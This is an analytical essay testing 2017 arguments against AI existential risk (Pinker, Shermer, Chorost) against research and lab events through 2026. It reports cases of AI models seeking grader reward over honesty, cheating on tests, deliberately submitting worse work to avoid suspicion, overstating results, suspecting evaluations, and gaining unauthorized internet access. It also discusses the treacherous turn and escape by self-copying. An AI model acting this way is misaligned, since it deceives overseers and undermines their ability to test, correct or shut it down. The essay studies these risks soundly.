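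The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AIs may have alien motivations, but argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that such AIs can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. His argument answers MIRI better than anything in Shermer's article does, because it allows for machines that want things. It depends on developers knowing which situations matter and how the AI would behave in them.

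### Brilliant and imbecilic

Finally, Pinker argues that the doom scenario contradicts itself. It requires clever people to foolishly hand over control without testing the AI, and it requires an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding.

The usual reply is that the AI could know its makers would hate what it was doing and do it anyway, just as a tax lawyer knows what Congress meant by a law and still looks for the loophole. Its behavior would depend on whether its training made it care about what they meant. Intelligence in this debate means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, so an AI with a zero-sum motive could still be intelligent, though a reader named BillG wrote in a comment under Shermer's column that he wouldn't call it that.

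In a 2016 reply to the blogger Brett Hall, Häggström considered whether a clever enough machine could see that its goal was silly and drop it. A paperclip maximizer would use its present goal to judge whether to start caring about people instead. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. To be confident that the machine would reform, Hall would have to assume that there is an objectively true morality, that this morality gives high priority to human welfare, that a sufficiently intelligent machine can discover it, and that the machine would then act on it. Singer's escalator argument depends on something like the last two assumptions, but many people who understand morality well still behave badly.

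An AI can also be brilliant at a task and still miss something obvious about it. In his 2021 post, Häggström describes an AI that solved puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a maze, at a superhuman level. It apparently never learned that a box pushed into a corner is stuck, which every human player soon notices. Nobody knows whether a machine able to take over the world would still have such gaps, but Pinker can't rule them out by definition.

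### Pinker and Alexander on motives

Pinker's exchange with Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026 repeated much of this debate. In his September letter, Pinker called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximizer. He was also puzzled that Alexander had accused him of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker's 2015 remark was about the psychology of machines in dystopias, so the accusation fits Shermer's line about male writers better.

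Pinker first argues in his letter that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He thinks doomers instead treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that runs from animals through people to an omniscient machine. In his view, a machine with a bad goal might lack the particular skills needed to pursue it.

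Alexander replied in October that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He added that mental abilities tend to occur together. Researchers have found a general factor of intelligence in people, other primates and rats, and the AIs that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. If he is right, a machine that excels at science will probably be good at strategy too. But this evidence doesn't show what the machine would use its abilities for.

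As the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins tells it in her satirical scorecard, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Pinker takes comfort that people make the chips and generate the electricity that AI runs on, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power. Dependence on people does give a machine a reason to keep them alive, whatever its goal, but only until robots can do the same work. In the AI 2027 passage that Pinker quotes, the AI shows no anger or lust for power, and it kills people only after its factories have spread and people have become an "impediment".

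The two men also argued about whether machines can suffer. Robbins reports that Alexander pointed to a "pain vector" inside a model, and that Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". That question matters for how people ought to treat AI, but an AI that couldn't suffer might still be dangerous. Robbins sides with Chorost and writes that a machine wants nothing because "it was built to please."

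### Pleasing the grader

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This is close to Chorost's universe of rewards and punishments. In 2017 Graves warned that a system trained this way might learn to pursue the reward itself and ignore what the trainer wanted. A weak system gets the most reward by cooperating, but a strong one might get more by taking control of the reward.

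In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured the beginnings of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). An obedient model and a reward-seeking one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply imitate an example.

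The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run with no safety training. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
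| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

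These results count against Shermer's assumption that a machine has only the aims programmed into it. Nobody at OpenAI set out to make o3 put its grader ahead of its users. The results are also a problem for Chorost. Rewards did make the late model honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but it broke its promise most of the time when it believed the opposite. A person who behaved that way would not have learned that lying is wrong, only when to avoid it. The results also weaken Pinker's case for trusting tests, since a model that aims to please graders will tend to do well on tests of its behavior.

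None of this amounts to a drive for power. The models were choosing how to finish coding tasks, and the versions of o3 had none of the safety training that a company would normally add before release. The method also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, which would be more like an acquired habit, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, which would be instrumental convergence.

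### Cheating on the test

A few other models have behaved a little more like the strawberry machine. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model got access to a task's correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite the independent evaluator METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its early submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

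A model that takes answers it wasn't given is acquiring a resource, and it doesn't need feelings to do that or to hide it. But both models were trying to complete a task, which is very different from trying to escape or take over. Pinker could add that the testers caught them, but a model is harder to catch when it doesn't write out its reasoning. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

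### Machines that learn from human writing

Neither Shermer in 2017 nor the people he was answering had today's language models in mind. Shermer asked what it would mean to program an emotion into a computer. A language model learns how angry, jealous or ambitious people talk and act without anyone programming this in, because it first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing and can't do that well otherwise. Whether it feels anything is a separate question. Its training data contains plenty of the alpha-male psychology that Pinker considers foreign to intelligence, as well as the dystopias he complains about.

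The same writing also weakens the idea of a completely alien mind. It is full of promises, apologies and arguments about fairness, so models start with more information about human values than the strawberry machine has. In the promise experiment, both sets of documents made the early o3 break its promises less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that mere exposure to so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent for the model.

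The behavior a model learns from human writing can change with surprisingly little further training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, though they hadn't trained it to say that.

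## Slow progress and the off switch, tested against events since 2017

Shermer also argues that, even if a machine can acquire dangerous aims without having feelings, AI develops slowly enough for people to see trouble coming and switch it off. In 2017 he took most of this argument from the industry. Schmidt thought humans would notice and turn the computers off, Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, and DeepMind had its "big red button". By 2024 Shermer was making the argument in his own words, writing in Skeptic that Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would come with road signs and leave us enough time "to grab the wheel". He added that if an unforeseen motive emerged in an AI, we would have time to reprogram it.

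Bostrom used "treacherous turn" for a change that comes without warning signs. An AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and stops behaving well once they can't. So Shermer is in effect denying that such a turn could happen. He may be right, since an AI might start scheming before it was good at it, and people would catch its early attempts.

The red button came from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. They showed that a machine that learns from rewards can also learn to avoid being interrupted, because interruptions change the rewards it collects. They proved that some common learning methods don't have this problem and that others can be modified to remove it. The proof assumes that the button works when somebody presses it, but people worry that it wouldn't work on a superintelligence.

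### Why 2017's critics doubted there was time

Torres objected that incremental progress in most technologies is little evidence of how AI will progress. Unlike a car, an AI might design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still. If this loop, called recursive self-improvement, ran fast enough, people would have little time to react. Torres calculated that a simulated human brain could do the work of a PhD in under five minutes.

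Whether AI that builds better AI leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24, so progress would explode within two years unless something physical stopped it. If each generation takes 90% as long as the one before, the limit is ten years. If the problems get harder as fast as the researchers get better, every generation takes 12 months and there is no explosion, even with machines doing all the research. Torres admitted that nobody knows how likely an explosion is. Nine years later, the futurist Ramez Naam still took the skeptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

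Graves's objection applies even without an intelligence explosion. In *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, he compares a superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software only while its antenna can receive and its update program works. If either fails, they lose the probe. Likewise, people can repair a very capable AI only if they have already built it to accept repairs and shutdowns, and Graves thought this would require solving several open research problems.

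He adds an example from ordinary programming. The designers of the C language chose an easy way of handling text over a secure one, and programmers have been patching the resulting security holes ever since. Safety may be just as hard to add to an AI afterwards. This is a good answer to Ng, because it gives engineers a reason to start work before the danger arrives. It is a weaker answer to Shermer, who also called for checks at every stage in his column.

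### Has AI been slower than predicted?

Shermer's premise that AI progresses slowly was fair for most of the field's history. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. But forecasts from around the time of the column underestimated progress. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for AI matching people at high-school essays was 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones in 2022.

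Graves cited a 2013 survey in which leading AI experts gave a median 50% chance that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2050. They gave the same odds that it would greatly surpass everybody in most professions within another 30 years. When the column came out, 2050 was 33 years away.

As of December 2026, AI can't do the work of most professions. Nurses, electricians and cooks work with their hands, and robots are well behind language models. In desk work, AI's results are uneven. Alexander mentions in his letter to Pinker that an internal OpenAI model has solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, which almost nobody had expected a year earlier.

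Yet when the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. The models stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings and favored their own output over better human work. So AI can solve a problem that defeated generations of mathematicians and still fall short of what an ordinary employer expects. The experts' 2050 date may still be about right for most professions, but it looks too late for many of the tasks within them.

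Alexander collected several of Pinker's low forecasts in his October letter. He dates the first to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In a 2022 debate, the AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't give the right number of trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right, and by his account Pinker guessed they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker noted that AIs couldn't yet infer that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

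These examples show a habit of treating whatever AI couldn't do at the time as a lasting limit. But an opponent chose them, and they don't refute Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of skills. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

On one common measure, Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement was wrong. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that length had been doubling about every three and a half months for recent models, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. The original estimate was a doubling every seven months. These are coding tasks, which AI companies work especially hard on, so other abilities may be improving more slowly.

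### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks looking for signs of Torres's loop inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate, some of which come from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

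| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Growth of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers that figure very uncertain. The low result for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next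 year.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported that its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains.

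In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could do the most creative part of AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

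These findings conflict less than they appear to. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can speed up a laboratory whose people still supply the best ideas, and how much it helps depends on what was slowing the laboratory down. A company that doubles its rate of progress this way has accelerated a great deal, but an intelligence explosion would require each speedup to keep producing further ones, and none of these findings show that. But Shermer can no longer use the record of other technologies, such as cars, as a guide to AI's pace, because AI now contributes to its own development and they did not.

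### Gradual change with powerful AI

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a better case for gradual change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They start by granting that AI is transformative, and they expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on problems with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits Epoch's results.

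This is close to the protopia Shermer hopes for, but a breakthrough in capabilities wouldn't refute it, because a hospital can't reorganize itself around a new model in a week, however capable the model is. The three authors also want institutional reform, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defense against AI's dangers. They want to use the time available, as Shermer did when he ended his column by discussing fail-safe systems.

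The argument works best for harms that spread through the economy. It is less reassuring about a dangerous model inside the company that built it, since nobody outside has to adopt the model first. AI companies also adopt their own products unusually quickly, so slow adoption would protect us least where the most powerful systems are. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

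### Noticing and stopping

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, state Schmidt's point more carefully and call it the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. Each step is a chance to intervene, so people can prevent the disaster.

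Swoboda and colleagues accept that there will be chances to intervene, but they doubt that the later ones would help much. A superintelligence could copy itself to other computers, break into weapons systems, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. This reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as superhuman at nearly everything, including hacking and persuasion. An AI with serious gaps in its abilities might be dangerous and still be unable to stop people from switching it off.

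They think the best chance to stop a superintelligence comes before anyone builds one, but people must recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubted that people would do either, pointing out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause requested in the open letter of March 2023. Schmidt had changed his mind by then. He told a meeting of chief executives in 2023 that AI was an existential risk, though he was thinking more of malicious people than of a superintelligence.

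OpenAI, a leading AI company, paused some of its work in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. After a research model then gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

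This is the best evidence for Schmidt's original view. People noticed a problem, switched the machines off and made changes before switching them on again. It also fits Shermer's road signs, because the warning came from a model that was not yet powerful enough to do great harm. But an eleven-day stop is a much smaller sacrifice than a six-month one, and nothing suggests that this model tried to prevent it. The mind Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 could also have done more than a year of thinking in the 35 seconds before the output stopped, though today's models are nowhere near that fast.

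Problems in AI systems may get harder to notice. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a trial of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may still behave honestly and no differently than usual, but good behavior during a suspected test is weaker evidence of what the model would do when it thought nobody was checking.

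Outsiders also depend on companies to report the warning signs. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version put the central estimate just under two and granted that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

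The public still can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, but it shows how competition can keep the public from seeing signs of faster progress that are clear to the people closest to the work.

Competition also makes stopping risky, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision that critics cited in a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. Companies now talk about slowing down together. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects the theory that such warnings are a trick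 to raise share prices or shut out competitors. Even so, a company's sincere wish to slow down doesn't help much until its rivals agree to do the same.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Even if their fears are mistaken, Ng's comparison no longer fits, because he was talking about a problem too distant to work on, and these employees have to decide what to do with systems they already have.

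The most important evidence about the off switch comes from METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, today's low risk is weak evidence about whether people could control a much stronger system, and companies are working to overcome the limits that keep the risk low.

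### Winfield's conditions in December 2026

Events have changed the odds of some of Winfield's five conditions, whatever numbers one would have multiplied in 2017.

AI has partly reached human equivalence. Models surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and match the best forecasters, but they still fall short of a competent employee at open-ended work and can't do most physical jobs.

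No AI yet meets the condition of fully understanding itself, and Swoboda and colleagues note that even developers understand little of how their models work inside. But an AI may not need full self-understanding to improve its successors. Researchers improved AI for decades by trying things and keeping what worked, and an AI could do the same.

The condition that AI improves itself into a superintelligence has been partly met at most. AI probably accounts for much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, and its share of the work is growing. But people still direct the research and supply the best ideas, and no known system is a superintelligence.

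Winfield's condition that an AI grabs resources has not been met in the sense he meant. Models have taken answers and credentials they weren't given, and one gained some internet access, but these acts are minor compared with competing with humanity for energy and raw materials.

The condition that people fail to pull the plug is also unmet, since OpenAI paused its machines twice in 2026. Those pauses tested whether a company would stop its machines, but nobody has yet had to stop one that was more capable than its makers and was trying to keep running.
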